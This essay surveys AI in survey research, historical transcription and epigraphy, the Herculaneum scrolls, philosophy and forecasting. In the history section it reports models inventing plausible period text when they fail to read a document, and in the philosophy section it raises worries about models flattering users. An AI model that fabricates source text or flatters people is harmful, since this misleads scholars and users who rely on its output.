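Social scientists also collect new data by asking people questions, which is slow and expensive. Some have tried having language models answer as if they were those people. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys, including their age, race and political views, and asked how each would vote. The simulated votes closely matched the real pattern.

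Models can also predict the results of some experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments, which measured 476 effects in representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, participants see randomly assigned messages and researchers compare their opinions afterwards. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for studies not yet published, which GPT-4 couldn't have memorised.

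That is impressive, and unlike most claims in these fields, it can be checked against the results of real experiments. But correlation measures whether a model gets the pattern of effects right, not their size. If GPT-4 predicted exactly twice the true effect every time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but a campaign that relied on the predictions would expect to persuade twice as many people as it did. The experiments also measured what people said in a survey straight after reading something, not whether they still thought so a month later or acted on it.

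Simulated surveys do worse when researchers look beyond the averages. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), had ChatGPT play Americans and rate how warmly they felt towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the simulated answers varied too little, and the relationships between people's traits and their opinions often differed from the real ones. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later.

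Too little variation in a model's answers is a serious fault in political science. If half of a country rates a party at 20 and half at 80, the average is 50. A model that answers 50 every time gets the average right but does not show that the country is divided. Newer models may do better, but broader concerns still apply. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, warns that models used as stand-ins for people in economics can reproduce biases, and that simulated results may not hold outside the simulation.

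Simulating more people doesn't solve this. A poll of 10,000 real respondents chosen at random has a margin of error of about one percentage point. A model that overstates support for a policy by six points will still overstate it by six points after 10,000 answers, and the small margin of error will make the result look far more certain than it is. Researchers can discover this error only by asking real people. That may be least convenient just after a war or a financial crisis, when opinions have changed since the model's training data ended and researchers most want to know how.

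Simulation can still help researchers decide what to test. A team with 50 possible messages about vaccination and enough money to test five could use a model to choose the five, then run the experiment on people. This is worthwhile as long as the model's ranking is better than the team's own guess, and a poor choice would waste some survey questions rather than produce a false finding.

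## AI in history and the study of texts

Historians work mainly from what people wrote, so they spend much of their time finding, reading, translating and searching texts. Language models are good at all of this. A field that works on text could therefore gain more from AI than one that has to wait for laboratory experiments, which is the best argument against the claim that AI will speed up the sciences more than the humanities.

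So far, the argument holds best for tasks where scholars already know some of the right answers, such as reading a letter that an expert has transcribed. There is much less evidence that AI can work out what the letter means.

### Transcribing handwriting

Nobody can search a photograph of a handwritten letter for a name until someone has turned it into typed text. To test a program that does this, historians compare its output with an expert's transcription. The usual measure is the character error rate:

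$$\text{CER} = \frac{\text{characters to insert, delete or replace}}{\text{characters in the correct text}}$$

The word error rate counts wrong words in the same way. It is usually higher, because one misread letter makes the whole word wrong. If a program misreads one letter in each of two words in a sentence of 20 words and 100 characters, the character error rate is 2 per cent and the word error rate is 10 per cent.

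The best-known specialist program, Transkribus, can learn a type of handwriting from sample pages that the user has transcribed. In *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), the historian Mark Humphries and colleagues found that general language models transcribed more accurately than Transkribus when neither had samples to learn from. Transkribus read 73 to 80 per cent of the words correctly on the strictest count. When differences in punctuation and capitals were ignored, the language models got roughly 20 per cent more words right than Transkribus, and they cost about a fiftieth as much.

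Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy tested newer models in November 2025 on 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, totaling about 10,000 words. The table shows results on their strictest measure, from Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. The Transkribus figures are typical values for English documents.

| System | Character error rate | Word error rate |
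|---|---|---|
| Transkribus without samples | 8% | 20% |
| Transkribus with dozens of sample pages | about 3% | 6–8% |
| OpenAI's model | 16.81% | 23.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% |

About three-quarters of Gemini's errors were trivial or debatable, such as a comma in place of a full stop. Without them, its character error rate was 0.69 per cent. Experienced typists get about 0.95 per cent of characters wrong when they copy typed pages, which are easier to read. Gemini cost about one cent per page.

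Gemini read handwriting best when Humphries set its reasoning to the minimum. Training on proofs and code has made models much better at long chains of reasoning, but that skill doesn't seem to be why they read handwriting well.

Unlike a typist's errors, most of the remaining errors came from replacing what was on the page with something more probable, such as a modern spelling. Only 6 per cent of the errors were in names and numbers, but these can matter most, because the rest of the sentence may not show whether the writer meant 1765 or 1766.

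In 2026 Humphries found a way to catch most of these mistakes with little manual checking, and he describes it in Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*. He had two other models transcribe the same pages and flagged every word where either transcription differed from Gemini 3 Pro's. A person who checked the resulting 374 flags against the original images would find 106 of the 139 real errors (not counting punctuation and capitals) after reviewing only about 4 per cent of the text. The other 33 got through because all three models made the same mistake. For example, they all corrected a writer's misspelling, "Mooss", to "Moose".

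### Documents that are harder to read

Humphries found no invented text in his English documents, though one reader replied that Gemini sometimes skipped lines and substituted words in theirs. Other researchers have had much worse results with older or more complicated documents. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on transcribing medieval court cases. It transcribed three acceptably, with fewer than 30 per cent of words wrong, but returned nothing for two and invented text for nine. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 couldn't transcribe the documents at all. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* tested models on Chinese newspapers from the 1940s and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 made up historically plausible stories when they lost track of the text.

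If an AI transcription contains an invented line in the style of the period, a historian may trust it and quote it as evidence. Such a line is much more dangerous than a string of garbled letters, which a historian can see at once is wrong. *CHURRO* (2025) reports a case in which a model recognised an 18th-century Dutch document as a letter, couldn't read it, and wrote "This is a letter" in Dutch.

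A page's layout can affect how accurately AI reads it more than its age or language does. Hufe, Griesshaber and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, tested a system that extracts records from scanned pages. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of real records the system finds with the share of its records that are real, and has a maximum of 1. The system scored above 0.99 on German patent registers and French trade directories, including pages in old German type, but only 0.696 on American newspapers, where articles run across several columns and continue elsewhere on the page. On the patents and directories, it missed 32 of 10,128 records. It also produced 144 records that weren't in the answer key, but most of these were real entries that the human annotators had overlooked.

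Models have improved since then, at least on modern documents. In the University of Basel's *RISE Humanities Data Benchmark*, the best models score about 98 out of 100 for transcribing 20th-century forms in German and French. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score about 91 on the harder task of extracting data from index cards in several languages. Specialist tools may still be better on a wider range of material. In *New Text Titan I ter and how it compares to ChatGPT*, Transkribus claims that its tool makes about a third as many character errors as the best general model it tested, though the company chose the documents from its own collection.

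### Restoring and dating inscriptions

Epigraphers study texts carved or written on durable materials such as stone and metal. Many inscriptions have missing letters, and others have no surviving record of their date or place of origin. Scholars fill the gaps by looking for parallels, which are inscriptions with similar wording.

Nobody knows for certain what a lost passage said, but researchers can test a restoration system by hiding letters in undamaged text. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, hid between one and ten letters of Greek text and tested whether their system, Ithaca, could restore them. They had trained it on a collection of 78,608 inscriptions. When six letters were missing from one Athenian decree, Ithaca's first suggestion was the correct word, "alliance". It also suggested "assembly", which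 often appears in such decrees.

Ithaca's first suggestion was right 62 per cent of the time. Historians were right 25 per cent of the time working alone and 72 per cent of the time with Ithaca's top 20 suggestions. They apparently used their knowledge to reject suggestions that fitted the wording but not the context. The experiment had only two historians, so it is weak evidence of how much epigraphers in general would gain.

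Ithaca also contributed to a dispute about Athenian history. Scholars had traditionally dated a group of decrees to before 446 BC, partly from the shape of a letter, but more recent work put many of them in the 420s. The researchers removed these decrees from the data and trained Ithaca on the rest. It dated them to 421 BC on average, close to the newer view. Ithaca was given only transcribed text, so it couldn't have relied on the shape of the letter. But it was trained on dates that historians had given to other inscriptions, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on theirs.

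Google DeepMind released Aeneas, a successor for Latin, in July 2025 after training it on more than 176,000 inscriptions. According to the company's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), the model's 20 best suggestions include the right one 73 per cent of the time for gaps of up to ten letters, and 58 per cent of the time when the gap's length is unknown. It picks the right Roman province out of 62 for 72 per cent of inscriptions. On average, its dates fall about 13 years outside the range historians give. If historians date a tombstone to AD 100–150 and Aeneas dates it to 160, the error is ten years.

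DeepMind and its university partners ran a larger trial, with 60 texts and 23 people who work with inscriptions. The participants, who ranged from master's students to professors, did the tasks under time pressure, first alone and then with either parallels that Aeneas had found or both its parallels and its predictions. Alone, they got 39 per cent of the missing characters wrong, according to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*. AIhub's *AI for the ancient world* (2025) reports that historians with Aeneas did better than either historians or Aeneas alone at restoring texts and working out where they came from. Whalen, a journalist at The Debrief, reports that the experts' dates were off by an average of 31 years when they worked alone, compared with 13 years for Aeneas alone.

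The historians found the parallels a useful starting point in 90 per cent of cases, and their confidence rose by 44 per cent. Confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, though, and a critic quoted by Whalen points out that a useful starting point may still be wrong. Because the historians always worked alone first, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Real gaps could be harder to fill than the ones researchers create. People sometimes erased words on purpose, as Romans did with the names of disgraced emperors, and the surrounding text may give no hint of what they removed. Ithaca's training data also included earlier scholars' proposed restorations, so it may have learned some of their mistakes.

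DeepMind's best-known example is harder still to check. The *Res Gestae* is the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, and historians disagree about when he wrote it. Aeneas gave two likely periods, a smaller peak around 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20, which match the two main theories. Sommerschield called this "a really exciting result" (Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*). It shows that the system can represent uncertainty sensibly. But Aeneas learned to date texts from historians' own dates, so its estimate isn't independent evidence and doesn't settle their disagreement. The similarities it found between the *Res Gestae* and Roman legal documents may be more valuable, since historians had not noticed them before and can now check them in the texts.

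### Reading the Herculaneum scrolls

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it buried a library of about 800 scrolls at Herculaneum and turned them to charcoal. Most are too fragile to unroll. X-ray scans can show the layers of papyrus inside, but the ink is also made of carbon, so it barely stands out. In March 2023 two technology entrepreneurs and the computer scientist Brent Seales launched the Vesuvius Challenge, which offers prizes for reading the scrolls without opening them.

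A particle accelerator produces a detailed three-dimensional X-ray scan of the scroll, and software traces the rolled sheet through the scan and flattens it into a page. A machine-learning model then marks where it detects ink, and papyrologists, who specialise in ancient texts on papyrus, read the letters. Understanding AI's *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls* describes how a contestant noticed a faint crackle pattern that ink had left on the surface. A student, Luke Farritor, trained a model on the pattern, used its results to find more crackle, and trained it again. The first word to appear was the Greek for "purple".

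A sealed scroll has no known text to compare a reading with, so the judges of the first grand prize had to check the entries in other ways. Live Science's *Scroll charred in Mount Vesuvius eruption partially deciphered, earning researchers $700,000 prize* explains that contestants had to recover four passages of 140 characters, with at least 85 per cent of the characters legible. The judges reran the winners' code and compared images from different teams. The ink detectors also weren't based on Greek letters, so they couldn't fill a gap with a plausible word, as a language model might.

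A better scan of the same scroll, in which the ink is directly visible, later provided stronger confirmation. The letters match the prize-winning text one to one, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026). That announcement, made on 25 June, mainly reported that the team had read the surviving part of another scroll, PHerc. 1667, from beginning to end. Earlier attempts to open the scroll had destroyed its outer layers and left a core about 8 centimetres high, out of an original 19 to 24. The team recovered the lower parts of about 22 columns, with gaps, from a work on ethics that is probably Stoic and dates from the 2nd century BC. In a third scroll, they found the title and author, which identify it as Book 8 of *On Gods* by the philosopher Philodemus.

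Progress then sped up sharply. The night before the announcement event, the team unwrapped about 140 columns of the scroll that had won the first prize. Federica Nicolardi, the project's lead papyrologist, said that until recently the team had been recovering only about 10 per cent of the columns (Marianas Variety's *Complete text of carbonized Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time*). People still have to help with the unwrapping, and Vesuvius Challenge says that full automation is needed to get through the collection in a reasonable time (*A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*). More than 600 scrolls remain unopened (CBS News' *Scientists decipher new secrets from ancient scrolls scorched by Vesuvius eruption*).

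This could change the study of ancient philosophy more than AI has so far changed economics. Few ancient works of this kind survive elsewhere, so each new scroll may contain arguments that no living person has read.

### Tests of historical reasoning

Researchers have mostly used exams to test whether models can handle questions that hidden letters and better scans can't resolve, such as why Augustus described his reign as he did.

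Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, tested language models on questions from the history exam that Polish students take at the end of school. The models scored close to the maximum overall, but did consistently worse on Polish history than on world history. They also made two kinds of mistake that a high average can hide. They sometimes placed an answer in the wrong period, or reasoned from what a source says instead of analysing the source itself. Suppose a government newspaper from 1951 reports a record harvest. A model making the second mistake might conclude that food was plentiful, whereas a historian would ask why the government wanted people to believe it.

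*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) sets harder questions. Specialists wrote 400 of them about the examination system that selected officials in imperial China for more than 1,300 years, and about the system's history. The questions have 10,891 scoring criteria, or about 27 each. Even the best of the 18 models tested struggled with complex research questions.

Other tests mostly cover factual knowledge. One uses 36,000 data points about more than 600 past societies, according to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). The survey also found that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on historical tasks. Poor recall may matter less than it seems, because historians can give a model the documents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) made this point about a historian's experiments with AI, all of which included the original sources.

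Examiners can use scoring criteria to reward a model for using evidence they expected, but the criteria are less useful for judging an original argument that the examiners may not have thought of. Hufe and colleagues argue that a single number can rarely capture the most important contributions to history and that expert historians have to judge them. They therefore built Chronos to work with a historian rather than do research alone.

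Even a search for sources involves some interpretation. *HistoRAG* (2026) describes a system that finds passages from across the whole period being studied and gives them to a language model. A historian might ask, for example, how newspapers wrote about divorce between 1900 and 1980. If an ordinary search takes 90 per cent of its passages from the 1970s, because more of those papers are online, the model may write a fluent summary that contains no errors but hides seven decades of change. *HistoRAG* warns that when an AI agent chooses passages by itself, the historian can't see or challenge its choices, and says that historians should still decide which sources matter and what they mean.

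### Whether faster access means faster understanding

Humphries expects automatic transcription to speed up historical research enormously and make some previously impossible projects feasible. Mary Beard, a classicist at Cambridge, called Aeneas potentially "transformative", according to the BBC's *Gaps in our knowledge of ancient Rome could be filled by AI*. Jackie Baines and Edward Ross, classicists at the University of Reading, told Science News that such tools give researchers more time to draw connections across the ancient world.

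How much time AI saves historians depends on how they spend their time. If transcription takes up 40 per cent of a project, the other 60 per cent remains even if AI transcribes instantly, so faster transcription alone can let the historian finish at most about 1.7 times as fast.

But this calculation assumes that her project stays the same. At one cent a page, she could transcribe 5,000 pages for $50 and ask a question that no one could have afforded to answer by hand. FromThePage, a transcription platform, says that volunteers tend to avoid old account books because the tables are tedious to copy, but will happily correct Gemini's draft. It expects this to make large economic histories much easier to write, including studies of slavery that rely on financial records. The company sells transcription tools, but it bases its claim about volunteers on years of watching what they choose to do.

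Scholars who edit historical documents for publication are more divided. Few readers of a published edition will ever see the manuscript, so an editor has to correct every error, and proofreading an AI draft can use up much of the time it saved. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* reports that some projects find the drafts worthwhile, while others still have historians and students transcribe everything. Humphries himself thinks AI transcriptions are good enough to make archives searchable, but only a starting point for a critical edition.

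There may soon be too few experts to read the text recovered from the scrolls. Maria Konstantinidou of Democritus University of Thrace told Understanding AI that there are already many works nobody has had time to understand. Seales told CBS News that experts now have to read, edit and interpret what the scans reveal.

Historians also worry that students will lose the skills they need to check AI's work. Humphries thinks his method helps, because it still needs trained people and directs their attention to the original page. But many of those people learned to read old handwriting by transcribing whole documents, and a student who looks only at the 4 per cent of words on which the models differ may not get enough practice to notice when all the models are wrong.

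## AI in ethics and philosophy

If AI is weak at philosophy, a likely reason is that its arguments can't be checked against a source, as a historian can check an AI transcription against the manuscript. Someone who doubts an AI's argument that it is wrong to eat meat can test it only against other arguments.

### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, argued in two posts from 2019 that AI will probably be weak here. The posts are *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* and *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, and the argument goes roughly like this:

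1. Philosophy deals with questions that nobody has an established method for answering.
2. Without a method, developers have too little to train an AI on.
3. They also can't tell whether the training has worked.
4. They will probably spend more on technical skills anyway, because customers want those more.
5. AI will therefore speed up technology more than philosophy, which is dangerous because a good long-term future depends on getting some hard philosophical questions right.

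One such question is whether insects, or some AI programs, deserve moral concern.

Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle a debate. Philosophers answer each argument with a counterargument, and no set number of rounds is guaranteed to end the exchange. He compares this to a computer that may keep revising its answer forever. If it can solve the problem, it will eventually stop, but nobody watching can know whether its current answer is final.

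Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both after learning something. He thinks an AI might learn evaluation from examples. But there is little data on how people come up with new ideas, and the changes in how philosophers reason happen in their heads, where nobody can record them. A developer could build only the evaluator and search for the arguments it scores highest, but Dai sees no way to be confident that this would end well. Even a model that agreed with human philosophers on every question they had tried might fail on a kind of question nobody has thought of yet.

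### What a proof can settle

Some moral philosophy does have an established method, because it consists of proofs. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to combine many people's interests into one judgment of what is best overall. He assumed that each person is consistent about risk. This means that someone could give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest average utility. He assumed the same of an impartial planner, and added that if everyone affected is indifferent between two options, the planner is too. It follows that, apart from a constant, the planner must value outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

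$$W = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$$

A case with two people shows why. Policy X gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, policy Y does the reverse, and policy Z gives them 5 each. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives each of them an average of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z, and the planner must be too. The planner values the toss at the average of X and Y. An impartial planner thinks X and Y are equally good, so the toss is worth as much as X. The planner therefore can't prefer Z, the equal outcome, to X.

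Many people find this hard to accept. The proof shows that they have to give up a premise, but not which one. They could say that the toss is fairer than choosing X because it gives Ben a chance, so the planner shouldn't value it as the average of its outcomes. A defender of the theorem could reply that these numbers are utilities, not sums of money, so they already reflect that an extra pound matters more to a poor person. But then someone has to argue that a number based on choices between gambles measures how well a person's life is going.

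Population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, has similar results. If the best population is the one with the most total wellbeing, then 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, are better than 10 billion very happy people at 100 each. If the best population is instead the one with the highest average wellbeing, a different problem arises. In a population of 1,000 people at 100, adding one tormented person at -100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding 1,000 people with good lives at 50 lowers it to 75, so adding the tormented person counts as better. In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any theory that meets a few modest conditions has at least one implication that most people find very hard to accept.

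A proof assistant like Lean could check theorems of this kind, and AI systems that can prove research-level mathematics may well find new ones. Someone would still have to pick out the interesting theorems, because it is easy to produce trivial variations on a known one. Dai's argument therefore applies mainly to the choice between premises, which a proof clarifies but does not settle.

### Agreement about bad arguments

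Daly's *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement* quotes Peter van Inwagen's view that metaphysics has no established facts to learn, apart from facts about what people have thought. But philosophers can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. The textbook *Learning from Arguments* defends ten controversial conclusions, and its author is certain that five of them are wrong but considers the arguments serious enough to teach.

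In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to capture this kind of agreement as data. They collected 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, the mind, politics and AI safety. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was, how strongly it attacked that target, and how clear and correct it was.

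One of the texts claims to refute the common view that facts alone can't imply what anyone ought to do. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique makes the plausible but mistaken objection that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only reports a belief. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique, which scored 0.95, 1 and 1, finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, because saying that all her beliefs are true endorses her moral beliefs too. The model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

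Four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques to test how far people agree, and two others scored some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings about their differences, and changed a score only if they heard a good reason to. Only three large disagreements remained. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. One of the three remaining disagreements was about how convincing an intuition was, and the dispute over Harsanyi's premises tends to end in the same kind of disagreement.

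This is encouraging, but the group of raters was small, and Cooper alone supplied about two-thirds of the dataset's 1,458 ratings. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

The best model tested, GPT-5, was getting close to the human raters. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on a combined measure, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208. More capable models generally did better. Models may have done well partly by recognising style, because the long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong, while the AI-written ones were disproportionately weak. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may have closed the gap.

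Developers therefore have some data to train on and some way to measure success. But the dataset tests evaluation, the part of philosophy that Dai thought an AI might learn, and it scores answers against other people's judgment. It is also slow to extend, because rating a short text and critique took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work, whereas Lean automatically gave AlphaProof feedback on tens of millions of statements. A judge model could do the rating instead, but someone would have to check how good its judgment is.

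The extra reasoning that has helped models so much in mathematics made little difference to how well they ranked critiques. Claude Opus 4.1's error was 0.086 with it and 0.090 without, while Claude Sonnet 4's error rose from 0.098 to 0.112 when it was used. Random ranking had an error of 0.173. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill didn't transfer to this task.

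### What other benchmarks measure

Good tests of AI in philosophy are scarce. The review *LLMs4All* lists Project Gutenberg, an online library of about 75,000 books, among its benchmarks and resources for philosophy, although the library has no questions for a model to answer and be graded on.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them. For example, if a law bans vehicles from a park and an ambulance drives in, a judge who follows the law's exact words may rule against the driver, while one who looks to its purpose may not. An examiner can check whether a model knows what each theory implies, which is useful for a lawyer to know. But a model could get full marks without giving any reason to prefer one theory to the other.

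Some moral benchmarks measure a model's values without grading them. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) asks models for advice on dilemmas linked to particular values, such as respect for authority. A judge model decides which action the advice supports, and the score is the share of dilemmas in which the advice agrees with the value. A model that always sides with the boss gets a high score for authority, even if the boss is sometimes wrong.

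### Ratings of AI moral advice

The best-known results come from asking the public to rate AI's moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in a *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

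These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to people recruited online. Suppose a woman asks whether to report her brother for a minor benefit fraud. A reply that sympathises with her and weighs loyalty against honesty may seem wiser than one that bluntly tells her to report him, even if the blunt reply is right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such studies should be treated with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

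In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral explanations without knowing who wrote them. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher than the human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the high ratings to GPT-4's writing style. It also points out that the human explanations came from undergraduates, who are much easier to beat than professional ethicists.

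Specialists may notice faults that other readers miss. The review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes earlier research in which non-specialists found GPT-3's text comparable to the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, while professionals could detect differences. GPT-3 is now very old, but the result is a reason to check who did the rating before trusting a high score.

People's willingness to follow advice isn't a good test of its quality. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice influenced participants' judgments about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, even when it gave no argument. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred AI's advice in 27 per cent of dilemmas at first, in 47 per cent after judging its quality, and in 53.7 per cent when they didn't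 know it came from AI. The study concludes that AI can give ethical advice of expert quality, but it bases this on how people perceived the advice. Growing trust in AI's advice is harmful if the advice is bad.

### Training AI to be better than its teachers

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, and is fairly optimistic about future models. The blogger estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

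One of its proposals relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would grade AI systems on their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, and developers would use the grades to train a system slightly better than the graders. That system would grade the next one, and so on. But small errors could build up over many rounds. If the first graders slightly overrate confident writing, each new grader may overrate it more, and nobody would have an independent measurement to reveal the drift.

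In another proposal, which the essay credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several systems with different habits of reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simplicity. They would find out which system does best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it about ethics. This would probably weed out careless reasoners. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning may not be enough in ethics if it starts from the wrong intuitions. Two systems could predict elections equally well and still disagree about whether equality matters for its own sake.

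Graders may also penalise a correct answer because it seems strange. A podcast from Forethought, the research group that published the essay, discusses the worry that selecting against "weird" moral conclusions could lock in mediocre ones. Graders in Europe in 1700, for example, would probably have marked down an argument that women should vote.

### Whether AI could speed up human philosophy

AI could help philosophers without replacing them. Dai himself calls human philosophy "painfully slow", since people have worked on some of its problems for thousands of years without a final answer. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, think AI tools could do as much for the subject as writing did. These tools would find relevant literature, suggest objections, translate arguments into formal logic, answer questions as a particular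 philosopher might have, and look for conflicts between a philosopher's beliefs. For example, they would quickly show someone who thinks only consequences matter that this view conflicts with their belief that a surgeon must never kill one patient to save five with the organs.

Clay and Ontiveros count it as progress if philosophers learn more philosophical truths or get closer to doing so. Better tools make this more likely, but someone still has to judge what the tools produce. If a model suggests 100 objections to a paper, the author needs about 17 hours to consider them at ten minutes each, and many may be worthless. Like programmers, philosophers could end up with far more material than they have time to review.

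Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned Dai's conclusion in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He noted that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so the question is whether AI makes the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He thought AI might instead slow the gap's growth, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement, though he called this intuition fragile. Dai replied that the obvious ways of using machine learning to speed up philosophy seemed risky, and that companies would probably put more money into technical ability. His point about investment doesn't depend on philosophy being uncheckable, so it could hold even if all the training proposals work.

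Philosophers who use AI may get flattery or common opinion instead of useful criticism. Cooper and colleagues worried that training models to please users would harm the models' judgment, and that safety training would make them worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. They were reassured to find that more capable models still judged critiques better. But they had asked the models to rate arguments as a neutral judge would, and flattery is a greater risk when a philosopher pastes in her own draft and asks whether it works.

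## Training AI on forecasting questions with known answers

Later events test many judgments about politics and the economy, though they cannot show that a moral premise was right. If someone says in March that a government will probably fall by September, anyone can check in September whether it did. Developers can therefore train models on resolved questions, which are forecasting questions with known outcomes. The model reads the news up to a certain date and gives a probability, and its reward depends on what happened.

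If training on forecasting questions teaches good judgment in general, AI could practise on social questions with known answers, much as it practises on mathematics problems. That would weaken the claim that AI improves quickly only in technical fields.

### The Brier score

A forecast of 60 per cent isn't simply right or wrong, so the verifier needs a way to score it. A point for being on the right side of 50 per cent would give a model no reason to distinguish 51 per cent from 99. Most researchers use the Brier score instead:

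$$(p-y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the reported probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Suppose the true probability is 0.6. A forecaster who reports 0.6 has an expected penalty of $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. Exaggerating to 0.8 raises it to $0.6 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 0.8^2 = 0.28$. In general, if the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

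$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Forecasters can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when $p = q$, so they do best by reporting what they believe. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because the first term varies from question to question. Even a perfect forecaster would average 0.24 on questions like this one.

A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecast better. In the example, the forecaster who exaggerated gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 60 per cent of the time. Clearly distinguishing the honest forecaster's advantage from chance would take about 90 independent questions of this kind. A proof checker, by contrast, reliably shows whether each attempt is correct.

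### Training experiments

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. People there trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 per cent. For each question, the team picked a random date on which the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. A second experiment added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

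The usual training method, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, made the model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance, and the model answers 0 on one attempt and 10 per cent on another. In nine cases out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the answer of 0 scores 0.01 higher. In the tenth it happens, and the answer of 10 per cent scores 0.19 higher. Over ten cases the answer of 10 per cent does better, gaining 0.19 against 0.09. But dividing by the standard deviation makes every difference the same size, so the answer of 0 is favoured nine times to one and the model learns to give unlikely events a probability of 0.

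Removing this scaling cut the share of the model's forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the probability range from 39.3 to 7.9 per cent. But the model then began to mix Chinese with English and write gibberish, so the team had to penalise both. The team also showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it could remember the outcome.

The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened.

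| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training and combining forecasts closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation, the trained model's bets against the market earned $52 on $433. Almost all the profit came from questions to which the market gave a probability between 40 and 60 per cent, and where the market's forecast was confident, the model did no better than chance. Even the original model made a profit, perhaps because its mistakes differed from the market's or because the headlines included some later news.

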